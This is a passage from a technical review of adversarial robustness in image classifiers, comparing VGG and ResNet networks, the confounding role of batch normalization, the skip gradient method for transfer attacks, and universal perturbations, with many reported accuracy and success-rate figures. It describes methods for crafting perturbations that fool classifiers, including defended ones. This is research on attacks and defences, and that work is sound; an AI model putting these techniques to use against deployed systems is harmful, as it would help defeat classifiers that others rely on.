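VGG-16 and ResNet-50 do not meet most of these conditions. They differ in depth and normalization, and VGG-16 has 138 million weights, most of them in its fully connected layers, while ResNet-50 has about 26 million. The original VGG-16 is also several percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50 on unaltered ImageNet images.

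Very deep plain and residual networks cannot be matched in both training and accuracy, because the degradation problem makes the plain network less accurate after the same training. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports almost identical errors for its 18-layer plain and residual networks, so that pair can be matched in both. A strong attack on them would be close to an ideal test of how residual connections affect robustness.

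### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven families. The networks included VGG-16, VGG-19 and three pre-activation ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They drew 1,000 validation images at random and attacked each network on the images it classified correctly. In their main comparison, the attacker had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error.

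They measured robustness mainly by the size of the smallest successful perturbation they could find. For the max norm, they repeated the fast gradient sign method in small steps, much like PGD, and searched for the lowest limit at which it worked. For the Euclidean norm, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the perturbation d that solves

minimize ‖d‖₂² + λ · max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

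The second term favors perturbations that raise the target class's logit above all others, by a margin of up to κ. Using the logits directly avoids the gradient masking that large logits cause with the cross-entropy loss.

Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image. The one-step version reached the chosen class less than 3% of the time, so it would have made every network look robust. Success rates can also mislead with a strong attack. When Su and colleagues required a large margin κ, the attack almost never succeeded on a small MobileNet, even though it was one of the easiest networks to fool. They attributed this to differences in the range of the logits between networks.

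More accurate networks generally needed smaller perturbations. Su and colleagues fitted a line to six networks on the accuracy–robustness frontier, meaning that no other network was both more accurate and more robust. For the max norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the line is

size of perturbation = 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

Halving the error thus lowers the required perturbation by about 0.02, or 5 levels out of 255. For four of the six networks, the line gives these values, which are not the individual measurements:

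| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Perturbation on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 9.6 levels |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 6.5 levels |
| ResNet-152, pre-activation | 77.8% | 4.7 levels |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 2.8 levels |

ResNet-152 is easier to fool than VGG-16, but it is also more accurate, and both are on the frontier. The general trend for more accurate networks to be easier to fool roughly accounts for this difference, so skip connections need not have any special effect. However, the trend comes from only six networks, chosen because they were on the frontier. Some of the small MobileNets were both inaccurate and easy to fool, so low accuracy alone does not make a network robust.

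Su and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so differences in the mix of easy and hard images do not explain it. They also found it with CLEVER, a score that estimates, without running an attack, how large a perturbation must be to fool a network. CLEVER estimates the local Lipschitz constant from gradients sampled around an image, so it does not certify that smaller perturbations will fail.

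Networks of the same family had similar robustness, even when they differed in depth and number of weights. Size predicted robustness poorly. AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have about 60 million weights, but on the fitted line a successful attack on AlexNet requires a perturbation twice as large. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. But networks of the same family also tend to share normalization and training methods, which could partly explain their similar robustness.

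Within the ResNet family, deeper networks were slightly more robust in the max norm and also more accurate, with top-1 accuracy rising from 75.6% at 50 layers to 77.8% at 152. This is the opposite of the overall trade-off between accuracy and robustness, so a more accurate network is not necessarily less robust.

### Random changes to handwritten digits

In *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, Cheng and Hu (2020) report that non-residual networks are more robust than residual ones. They trained VGG-19, ResNet-50 and several other networks on the MNIST digits, then altered randomly chosen pixels. One kind of noise turned white pixels black, another turned black pixels white, a third inverted pixels of either color, and a fourth inverted pixels at the edges of the digit.

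All the convolutional networks classified about 99% of the unaltered digits correctly. After 200 changes, their accuracy was:

| Noise | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, pre-activation | One-hidden-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White to black | 74.8% | 44.7% | 48.9% | 40.6% |
| Black to white | 62.1% | 51.3% | 55.9% | 39.6% |
| Any pixel | 36.3% | 30.2% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Edge pixels | 73.2% | 39.7% | 56.3% | 60.9% |

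VGG-19 is ahead of the original ResNet-50 by 6 to 34 points. Cheng and Hu suggest that residual connections may explain the gap, but their own results give two reasons for doubt. The pre-activation ResNet-50 does as well as VGG-19 when any pixel can change, even though it also has skip connections. The one-hidden-layer network, which has none, does worse than both ResNets on two of the four kinds of noise.

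The networks also differ in size, although Cheng and Hu describe their complexity as comparable. VGG-19 has fewer than half as many layers as ResNet-50, but its ImageNet version has more than five times as many weights. Cheng and Hu also found that ResNets with 50 or more layers withstood the noise better than those with 18 or 34. The standard designs switch from two-layer blocks to bottleneck blocks at 50 layers, so depth may not be the only cause.

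More importantly, this noise is the same for every network and does not use the network's weights or gradients, so it is not a worst-case attack. The gradient-based attack DeepFool reduced a comparable convolutional network's accuracy to 13%. Cheng and Hu's results therefore show how well the networks tolerate damaged digits, but not how well they withstand attacks.

### Batch normalization as a confounder

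Batch normalization alone can make a network much more vulnerable. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without it and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each value by about 2 levels out of 255:

| Network | Batch normalization | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
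|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers | No | 87.9% | 52.9% |
| VGG, 8 layers | Yes | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| VGG, 13 layers | No | 91.7% | 40.3% |
| VGG, 13 layers | Yes | 93.0% | 28.5% |
| WideResNet, 28 layers | One layer only, with Fixup | 94.6% | 20.3% |
| WideResNet, 28 layers | Yes | 95.9% | 14.9% |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy by about one point in each network but lowered accuracy under attack by 5 to 17 points. The WideResNets did worse under attack than the VGG networks with either kind of normalization. But they are deeper and more accurate, and the 13-layer networks had a longer training schedule than the others. Galloway and colleagues say that future work should isolate the role of skip connections.

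Galloway and colleagues also tested a Euclidean limit, under which the gap looks much larger. Without batch normalization, the 8-layer VGG kept 65.6% accuracy, while the Fixup WideResNet kept 9.4%. The VGG's figure overstates its robustness. The Euclidean limit they chose allows every perturbation the max-norm limit allows, and more, so a perfect attack would have left the VGG with at most 52.9%. PGD evidently missed many successful perturbations on the VGG, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage.

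On ImageNet, whether the plain or the residual network looks more robust depends on whether the plain one uses batch normalization. Galloway and colleagues attacked pretrained networks from PyTorch with a much smaller limit, about 0.6 levels, and counted an image as correct if its class was still among the top five. VGG-16 kept 32.8% accuracy without batch normalization, as in the original design, and 22.0% with it. ResNet-18, which has batch normalization, kept 31.1%, slightly less than the original VGG-16 but about nine points more than the normalized one.

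Gradient masking probably does not explain these results, because networks without batch normalization were also harder to fool with perturbations computed on a different VGG. Galloway and colleagues did not, however, intend their tests as a full security evaluation. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) studies the effect of skip connections on transfer attacks of this kind.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, attribute the effect to the features a network learns. A robust feature still helps identify the correct class under the worst allowed perturbation. A non-robust feature helps on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it misleading. Batch normalization makes non-robust features easier to learn, so the network becomes both more accurate and more vulnerable.

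To test this, they built training images whose robust features belonged to one class and whose non-robust features belonged to another. A network with batch normalization at first classified the images by their robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them. It then lost most of those features and came to rely mainly on the non-robust ones. Without batch normalization, the network relied on the robust features throughout. On another dataset with only non-robust features, the network without batch normalization never did better than chance.

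*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) instead attributes the vulnerability to the mean and variance that batch normalization stores during training, which no longer fit once an attacker has shifted the values inside the network. This mismatch may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Benz and colleagues found similar damage with layer and group normalization, which compute their statistics from each image rather than using stored values. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.25, ResNet-50 kept 29.2% accuracy without normalization, 9.2% with batch normalization, 7.2% with layer normalization and 6.4% with group normalization.

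A matched comparison should use the same weight decay as well as the same normalization, because both can affect vulnerability. Galloway and colleagues point out that batch normalization was a confounder in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' work on image size and vulnerability. Galloway's group enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to as much as 112×112 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. When they adjusted weight decay to the image size, accuracy under attack stayed nearly constant across sizes.

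### VGG and ResNet with the same normalization

Benz and colleagues also trained VGG and ResNet both with and without batch normalization, which removes one of the confounders. They attacked the networks with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), using a Euclidean limit of 0.25 and a max-norm limit of 1/255. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and network | Batch norm. | Clean | PGD, Euclidean | CW, Euclidean | PGD, max norm | CW, max norm |
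|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | No | 71.59 | 15.55 | 16.66 | 1.79 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | No | 71.60 | 28.00 | 28.26 | 2.17 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Yes | 73.37 | 6.04 | 6.82 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.54 | 19.50 | 20.19 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | No | 91.89 | 34.01 | 34.37 | 63.18 | 63.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | No | 92.15 | 29.24 | 17.09 | 49.33 | 49.24 |
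| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Yes | 93.70 | 28.61 | 24.01 | 56.05 | 54.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Yes | 95.60 | 9.15 | 8.72 | 36.37 | 36.64 |

Without batch normalization, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have almost the same clean accuracy on each dataset. Under the Euclidean attacks, ResNet-50 is more robust by about 12 points on ImageNet, but VGG-16 is more robust on CIFAR-10. If skip connections had a large, consistent effect on robustness, the order should not reverse between datasets. Galloway and colleagues' results show a similar reversal, with the residual network behind on CIFAR-10 and ahead of the normalized VGGs on ImageNet.

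The size of the CIFAR-10 gap depends on the attack. Without batch normalization, ResNet-50 trails VGG-16 by 5 points under PGD and by 17 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack. PGD missed at least 12% of the images on which ResNet-50 could be fooled, so testing with PGD alone would have hidden most of the difference. The networks still differ in depth, width and number of weights, any of which could explain the gap.

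On ImageNet, the max-norm results are too close to zero to rank the architectures. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy is below 1% for every network in the table, even though no value can change by more than one level out of 255. Accuracy is higher under the Euclidean limit because that limit is much stricter at this resolution. Changing every value of a 224×224 image by one level gives a Euclidean norm of about 1.5, six times the limit of 0.25. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same change gives a norm of only 0.22.

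CIFAR-10 networks keep more accuracy at a limit of one level, but the usual limit is eight. The accuracy of the normalized WideResNet of Galloway and colleagues had already fallen to 14.9% at about two levels. These older figures do not come from AutoAttack, and adding stronger attacks or raising the limit can only lower them. Undefended networks of either kind therefore probably keep almost no accuracy at eight levels. Comparing them at smaller limits, or by the smallest successful perturbation as Su and colleagues did, is more informative.

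### Removing the skip connections

*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey, 2020) comes closest to a matched attack test. It compares small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with plain networks made by removing the skip connections. Each pair had the same depth, width and number of weights. In the narrowest networks, which had 4 filters per layer in the first stage, the residual version was consistently more robust, and its robustness increased with depth.

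The results were less clear when Cazenavette and colleagues doubled the width. At two of the depths they tested, the plain networks were more robust. The residual networks at those depths reached zero training loss very quickly, and the researchers suggested that the weights then stopped changing before robustness could improve. But they also reported that an ordinary feed-forward network became less robust late in training, which makes this explanation less convincing.

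The comparison has two larger problems. First, the deeper plain networks trained poorly, so some of their disadvantage under attack may reflect lower clean accuracy. Second, the only attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, which can miss many perturbations that would fool a network. Poor gradients in the plain networks would make them look more robust than they are, so this cannot explain why the residual networks usually did better. But the attack could also have missed perturbations that fool the residual networks, especially the ones with zero training loss, because their logits may be very far apart.

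The main subject of the paper is a different way of running a network, called deep pursuit. It treats the output of a layer as the solution w of an optimization problem for an input x:

minimize ½‖x − Bw‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of w), with no entry of w below zero

The aim is to reconstruct x from a few columns of the matrix B. A step of size 1 from w = 0 gives ReLU(Bᵀx − λ), where λ is subtracted from every entry. This is the same as an ordinary layer. Further steps bring w closer to the true solution. Deep pursuit updates all the layers together over several rounds, so later layers can also correct earlier ones.

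Deep pursuit became more robust in fewer rounds with skip connections than without them. Cazenavette and colleagues explain that information takes one round to pass from each layer to the next, and skip connections shorten the route. This advantage applies to iterative inference, but an ordinary ResNet computes its output in a single forward pass, so the result does not show that skip connections make it more robust.

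Benz and colleagues also removed the shortcuts from ResNet-20 and ResNet-56. They measured the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an image and at a slightly noisy copy of it, rather than accuracy under attack. A high similarity means the loss is nearly linear around the image, which earlier work had linked to robustness. Removing the shortcuts barely changed the similarity in ResNet-20. In ResNet-56, the change was clear early in training but marginal by the end.

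The early difference fits the theory of shattered gradients, which concerns deep networks at the start of training. The small final difference suggests that skip connections have little effect on how similar the gradients are in a trained network. Batch normalization had a much larger effect. Replacing it with Fixup in a residual network made the gradients more similar and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

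Gradient similarity is an indirect measure of robustness, and none of these studies tests a matched pair of plain and residual networks with PGD or AutoAttack, so skip connections could still slightly raise or lower robustness. The large differences between downloaded VGGs and ResNets are weak evidence that skip connections have an effect, because batch normalization alone can change accuracy under attack by more than ten points, and which of the two architectures is more robust can depend on the dataset.

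## Transfer of attacks and the role of skip connections

White-box attacks do not settle whether skip connections make a network easier to fool. Transfer attacks compute perturbations on a surrogate network and use them against a different target network. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues call skip connections a "security weakness" because having them in the surrogate makes it easier to compute perturbations that also fool other networks. This does not imply that a target with skip connections is easier to fool.

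### Giving the skip paths more weight

With Jᵢ again as the Jacobian of residual branch i, and g as the gradient of the loss at the output of the last of n blocks, the gradient at the input of the first block is

g · (I + Jₙ) · … · (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

Wu and colleagues multiply every branch's Jacobian by a decay factor q between 0 and 1:

g · (I + qJₙ) · … · (I + qJ₂)(I + qJ₁)

They call this the skip gradient method. For two blocks, the product is

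(I + qJ₂)(I + qJ₁) = I + qJ₁ + qJ₂ + q²J₂J₁

The path past both branches keeps its full weight, the paths through one branch keep a share q, and the path through both keeps q². Suppose that each block handles a single number, with J₁ = −1.5, J₂ = 0.2 and g = 1:

| Path | Ordinary gradient | With q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Past both branches | 1 | 1 |
| Through the first branch only | −1.5 | −0.75 |
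| Through the second branch only | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Through both branches | −0.3 | −0.075 |
| Sum | −0.6 | 0.275 |

The decay changes the sign of the sum. PGD with a max-norm limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would raise this number with the decay and lower it without.

In a deep network, the long paths lose almost all their weight. With q = 0.2, a path through five branches keeps 0.03% of its weight. In the earlier toy case with 54 blocks and r = 0.25, the average path length would drop from 10.8 blocks to 2.6.

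The decay applies only to the backward pass, so it leaves the surrogate's predictions unchanged and adds no computation to the attack. However, the attack no longer uses the true gradient of the surrogate's loss, which gives the best direction for a very small perturbation. Wu and colleagues found that decay strengthened one-step attacks on the surrogate itself, except when the perturbation limit was below about 2 pixel levels out of 255. At larger limits, a linear approximation of the loss is less accurate, so the gradient at the starting point is a less reliable guide.

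### How much the decay helps

Wu and colleagues first tried sending the gradient either through or around each residual branch in the last three blocks of a ResNet-18. With the ordinary gradient, the attack fooled VGG-19 on 52.5% of the images. Bypassing the last two branches raised this to 62.1%.

Using only the skip connections weakens the attack. In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), an extended version of the same work, Wang, Mo and colleagues explain that the gradient then carries very little information about the image. When q = 0, the whole product reduces to g, and the features that the branches respond to no longer directly shape the perturbation.

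In the main experiments, the decay applies to every block. Wu and colleagues used ten steps of PGD, with a max-norm limit of 16 levels, to attack 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all the surrogates classified correctly. The following success rates are for q = 0.5 against Inception-v3, a network whose blocks have several parallel convolutional paths but no skip connections. Some of the surrogates are DenseNets, which are related to ResNets but feed each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its stage.

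| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with decay |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

Decay helped with every surrogate, by 6 points for ResNet-18 and by 14 to 30 points for the others. The gains were far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was below one point.

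Wu and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that attacks transfer better when the surrogate has more skip connections. Among networks with the same type of block, those with more skip connections are also deeper. The DenseNets have far more skip connections than the ResNets and are better surrogates, but their design also differs in other ways. The pattern does not hold between the two types of ResNet. ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and ResNet-101 has 33, yet attacks from ResNet-34 succeeded more often with decay. Without decay, the five ResNets differ by less than four points. Against VGG-19, ordinary attacks transferred worse from the deeper ResNets than from the shallower ones.

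The best decay factor, q, was about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets. It depends mainly on the surrogate, so an attacker can tune it against any available network before attacking the target. With q = 0.2, attacks from ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 on 57.2% of the images. Two established ways to improve transfer, adding momentum to the attack and randomly resizing and padding the image at each step, reached 50.2% and 54.0%. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, adding decay to a combination of these two methods raised the success rate against Inception-ResNet-v2 from 71.1% to 80.5%.

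Larger perturbations could explain part of the gain, but they cannot be the main reason for it. Although all the attacks had the same max-norm limit, the root-mean-square change to the image was 6.3 levels for PGD and 7.7 with decay. The momentum attack, however, changed the image by 12.6 levels and still transferred less well.

### A good surrogate is not a weak target

An attacker can choose any surrogate. If a company removed the skip connections from its own classifier, the attacker could still compute perturbations on a public ResNet. To learn whether skip connections make a target vulnerable, we have to compare targets under the same attack. Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, here with q = 0.2 for ResNet-152 and q = 0.5 for DenseNet-201:

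| Target | Skip connections | ResNet-152, PGD | ResNet-152, with decay | DenseNet-201, PGD | DenseNet-201, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | No | 45.0% | 79.9% | 57.6% | 82.7% |
| SENet-154 | Yes | 29.4% | 61.8% | 39.8% | 72.0% |
| Inception-v3 | No | 26.6% | 57.2% | 36.0% | 65.5% |
| Inception-v4 | No | 21.0% | 48.6% | 31.8% | 58.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Yes | 19.1% | 45.4% | 25.9% | 55.0% |

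The plain VGG-19 is the easiest of these targets to fool in every column. Some of its errors may be unrelated to the attack, because Wu and colleagues chose images that the surrogates classified correctly, without requiring the target to do so, and VGG-19 is the least accurate network in the table. The last two rows are more informative because Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, listed by Su and colleagues as 80.2% and 80.4%. Inception-ResNet-v2, which has skip connections, was slightly harder to fool in all four columns, even though both surrogates have them too. The two targets also differ in depth and size, so this is not a matched comparison, but it does not support the idea that skip connections make a target easier to fool.

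The experiments show that one change to the gradient improves attacks from the eight surrogates. All eight have skip connections, so the experiments don't show whether residual networks make better surrogates than plain ones. For ordinary attacks, Su and colleagues found that VGG networks, which have no skip connections, made better surrogates than residual networks. Among their 18 ImageNet classifiers, perturbations computed on the VGG networks transferred very well to all the others, while most perturbations from other networks worked only within the same family.

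VGG's advantage may come from its lack of batch normalization. Benz and colleagues concluded that batch normalization makes perturbations transfer less well, and the 71.5% accuracy of Su and colleagues' VGG-16 matches that of the version without it. The VGGs are also much shallower than most of the other networks. Either difference could matter more than the missing skip connections.

### Short paths without skip connections

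Wang and colleagues extended the method to networks whose paths differ in length for reasons other than skip connections. In Inception-v3, each block has parallel paths with one, two or three convolutions and stacks their outputs as separate channels. Decaying the gradient once per convolution gives these paths the weights q, q² and q³. With q = 0.6, a path with three convolutions has 36% of the weight of a path with one. A vision transformer has skip connections around its attention layers and its fully connected layers, so the original method applies directly, treating each of these layers as a branch.

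They used q = 0.6 for all surrogates, again with ten steps and a limit of 16 levels. Each cell gives the success rate of PGD without and with decay:

| Surrogate | Against VGG-19 | Against SENet-154 | Against Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.5% → 56.8% | 17.8% → 37.9% | 13.7% → 27.0% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 14.7% → 18.9% | 7.6% → 10.7% | 7.6% → 9.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 28.1% → 41.4% | 11.8% → 20.1% | 29.6% → 44.9% |

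Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but it gains as much as ResNet-50 when the target is VGG-19 and slightly more when the target is Inception-v4. The gain therefore seems to come from shorter paths, and skip connections are only the most common way to provide them. The vision transformer gains much less. When Wang and colleagues tested its layers separately, removing the gradient through attention helped more than removing it through the fully connected layers. They suspect that attention picks up features specific to the surrogate.

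Decay also improved more elaborate attacks. Wang and colleagues combined it with 35 existing attacks on image classifiers, and it improved almost all of them. In a separate test, it helped an attack on language models. One of the 35 image attacks, SIA, transforms different parts of the image in different ways at each step. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, decay raised SIA's success rate against SENet-154 from 57.2% to 72.4%. Targeted attacks, which try to make the model predict a particular wrong class, improved too. The success rate of one against VGG-16 rose from 37.9% to 63.5%.

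### Why short paths might transfer better

Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information, such as simple textures and edges, that different networks share. Too much decay would then fail because the perturbation also needs information about the class. This explanation fits the decay factors that worked best, but it is only an interpretation of the success rates.

Wang and colleagues examined which parts of an image influence an attack on DenseNet-121. As they lowered q from 1 to 0.5, these regions grew from small patches to larger parts of the image. The resulting perturbations also lowered ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class, in one case from 41% to almost zero. The examples cover only four images, so they illustrate the idea of more general features but do not establish it.

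A related explanation is that ordinary attacks overfit to the surrogate by exploiting details that other networks lack. *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (2024) interprets the decay this way. Long paths combine the weights of many layers, so they plausibly depend more on the particular surrogate.

A rival explanation, which does not involve skip connections, is that perturbations transfer because networks behave almost linearly. Guo, Li and Chen (2020) take up this view from Goodfellow and colleagues in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They first removed the ReLUs from the last two stages of a plain VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. Without retraining, this raised an iterated attack's success rate against a wide ResNet from 64.3% to 76.7%, and with the best amount of retraining it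 reached 91.4%.

They then left the network intact and ignored the later ReLUs only in the backward pass. This method, linear backpropagation, reached 91.6% without retraining. With perturbations limited to about 8 levels, it raised the average success rate across five different targets from 51.5% to 78.4%. Changing only the gradient can therefore make a plain network a much better surrogate.

The two explanations overlap. A path that bypasses a branch also bypasses its ReLUs, so decay makes the backward pass of a residual network more linear. But the methods differ. Ignoring the ReLUs inside a branch makes the branch's gradient larger, which reduces the skip connection's relative weight. Guo and colleagues rescale the branch to prevent this, and report that adding the decay improves the attack further.

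Smoother gradients could also be part of the explanation. In the theory of shattered gradients, each ReLU layer on a path makes the gradients of two inputs less similar, so gradients through short paths should change direction less from one point to the next. That theory describes untrained networks, but attacks on trained ones also benefit from stable gradient directions. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, concludes that it helps to use gradients from several points around the image and to look for perturbations where the loss is flat.

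Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how closely an attack's direction agrees with the direction in which images of a class become less probable. They assume that moving an image in the latter direction would fool many networks. For one residual block with two inputs, a particular loss and certain conditions on the derivatives, they show that some decay factor below 1 gives at least as good an agreement as the ordinary gradient. The proof relies on what happens as the factor approaches zero. In the experiments, however, the attack using ResNet-50 worked best at a factor of about 0.2 and weakened below that, so the theorem does not explain why a moderate amount of decay works best.

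### Newer attacks and defended targets

The 2026 benchmark tested the skip gradient method alongside newer attacks, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. These are some of the methods that modify the surrogate or its gradient:

| Method | What it changes | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip gradient method | Decays the branch gradients | 73.2% | 45.9% | 18.9% |
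| Linear backpropagation | Ignores some ReLUs in the backward pass | 87.7% | 47.5% | 18.9% |
| BPA | Uses smooth derivatives for ReLU and max pooling | 96.9% | 84.9% | 41.4% |
| DRA | Retrains the surrogate to align its gradients with the data distribution | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% |

The benchmark's review of these results describes both early methods as substantial improvements, but they are now far behind newer methods. BPA and DRA do not depend on favouring the skip paths, so their success suggests that smoother gradients, and gradients that follow the structure of the data, matter more for transfer than skip connections.

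Defences reduce the benefit of decay to different degrees. Wu and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 trained on perturbations computed on other networks. Attacks from ResNet-152 succeeded on 12.5% of the images without decay and 31.6% with it. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 and weaker decay, which raised the success rate by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points against three more recent adversarially trained networks. The rate rose more, from 11.8% to 29.5%, against a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classification.

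The benchmark includes DiffPure, which cleans each image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) before classification. The skip gradient method succeeded against DiffPure on 15.0% of the images, and DRA succeeded on 75.3%. So a target that withstands attacks with decayed gradients may still fail against a perturbation from a better surrogate.

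## Universal perturbations across architectures

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes in advance and adds to every image, whereas the skip gradient method requires a new perturbation for each image. Several groups have compared how often universal perturbations fool residual and plain networks, but which type is easier to fool depends on the attack, the dataset and probably the trained copy of the network.

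### Building one pattern from many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the pattern v from a sample of images:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the first image x.
2. If the network already gives x + v a different label from x, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r, in the Euclidean norm, that moves x + v across a decision boundary.
4. Replace v with v + r. If this exceeds the size limit, replace it with the closest pattern within the limit.
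5. Go through the sample again until v fools the desired share of the images.

Step 3 uses DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current point and estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary from the logits and their gradients. With a max-norm limit of 10, step 4 clips every value to between −10 and 10. Several passes are necessary because a change that fools the network on one image can undo the effect on an earlier one.

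The method can produce different universal perturbations from the same sample, and it does not look for the smallest one. Five random orderings of the sample gave five different patterns for GoogLeNet, an early network without skip connections. The patterns looked alike but were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two.

The patterns also work on new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues normally used 10,000 training images, ten per class. With only 500, fewer than one per class, the pattern still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. Most images that fooled the network received one of a few dominant labels, perhaps because these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

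### Why one direction works for many images

The smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary is perpendicular, or normal, to that boundary. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, so its normal is the same for every image. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so the normals near different images could in principle point in unrelated directions.

A universal perturbation can be much more effective than random noise of the same size. On CaffeNet, a small plain network similar to AlexNet, a random pattern with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 fooled the network on 10% of the validation images, while a universal perturbation with the same norm fooled it on 85%.

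Some geometry shows how much alignment this takes. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance r. A pattern v crosses it if

‖v‖ · cos(angle between v and the normal) ≥ r

In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a boundary normal is typically about 1/√n in size, so a random pattern needs a norm of about √n·r to cross a boundary at distance r. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that this norm is roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet images. A 224×224 colour image has n = 150,528 values, which gives r ≈ 50. A pattern of norm 2,000 therefore needs a cosine of only 0.025 with each normal, which is almost perpendicular but about ten times better aligned than a random direction.

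To look for shared directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the normals for many validation images in a matrix and computed its singular values. These fell much faster than those of random vectors, so a few directions capture most of the normals. They then drew a random pattern of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 leading directions, and it fooled the network on nearly 38% of a new set of images.

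This is about what the flat-boundary calculation predicts. Within 100 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.1 with a given normal, and the cosine exceeds 0.025 for about 40% of normals. For half of the normals the cosine is negative, so the perturbation moves the image away from the boundary. The close match is partly luck, since images differ in their distance from the boundary and some normals lie partly outside the 100-dimensional space.

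The analysis explains why universal perturbations exist, but it covers only CaffeNet, not networks with skip connections. According to the theory of shattered gradients, skip connections keep the gradients for different images more alike in an untrained network. Universal perturbations depend on this kind of similarity, so if the effect survives training, residual networks should be easier to fool with a single pattern. Comparing the singular values of the normals in matched plain and residual networks would test this.

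### Singular vectors of the layer Jacobians

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, find a pattern without looking for any decision boundary. They choose a hidden layer and look for the pattern that changes its output most. Let A(x) be the Jacobian of that layer's output with respect to the image. To first order, the pattern v changes the layer's output by A(x)·v, so they

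maximize Σ ‖A(x)·v‖ᵍ over a batch of images, subject to ‖v‖∞ = 10

where the norm inside the sum is the q-norm and g = q. A high q gives more weight to the largest changes, and they mostly use q = 10. The solution is a generalized singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of each other.

To find it, they multiply v by the Jacobians, raise the size of each entry to the power q − 1 while keeping its sign, and multiply by the transposed Jacobians. They then keep only the sign of each entry, scale it to 10, and repeat. For one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the full matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so they compute the products by automatic differentiation instead of storing the matrix.

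The method needs very few images. With 64 of them, the best pattern for each network gave these results on the 50,000 validation images:

| Network | Layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% |
| VGG-19 | Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| ResNet-50 | First convolution | 60 | 44% |

Khrulkov and Oseledets point out that ResNet-50 has both the smallest singular values and the lowest fooling rate, and suggest that the singular value could measure a network's robustness. The evidence for this is weak. VGG-19 has a smaller singular value than VGG-16 in this table but a higher fooling rate. Another layer of VGG-16 has a singular value of 6,283, yet its pattern fools only 50% of the images.

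Singular values also depend on the scale of a layer's output. Multiplying a layer's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the singular value ten times as large. ResNet-50 has batch normalization and the original VGGs do not, so scale may explain part of the difference.

The 44% fooling rate for the pattern made on ResNet-50 is also below that network's true worst case, because the pattern made on VGG-19 fooled ResNet-50 on 47% of the images.

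### The 2016 fooling rates

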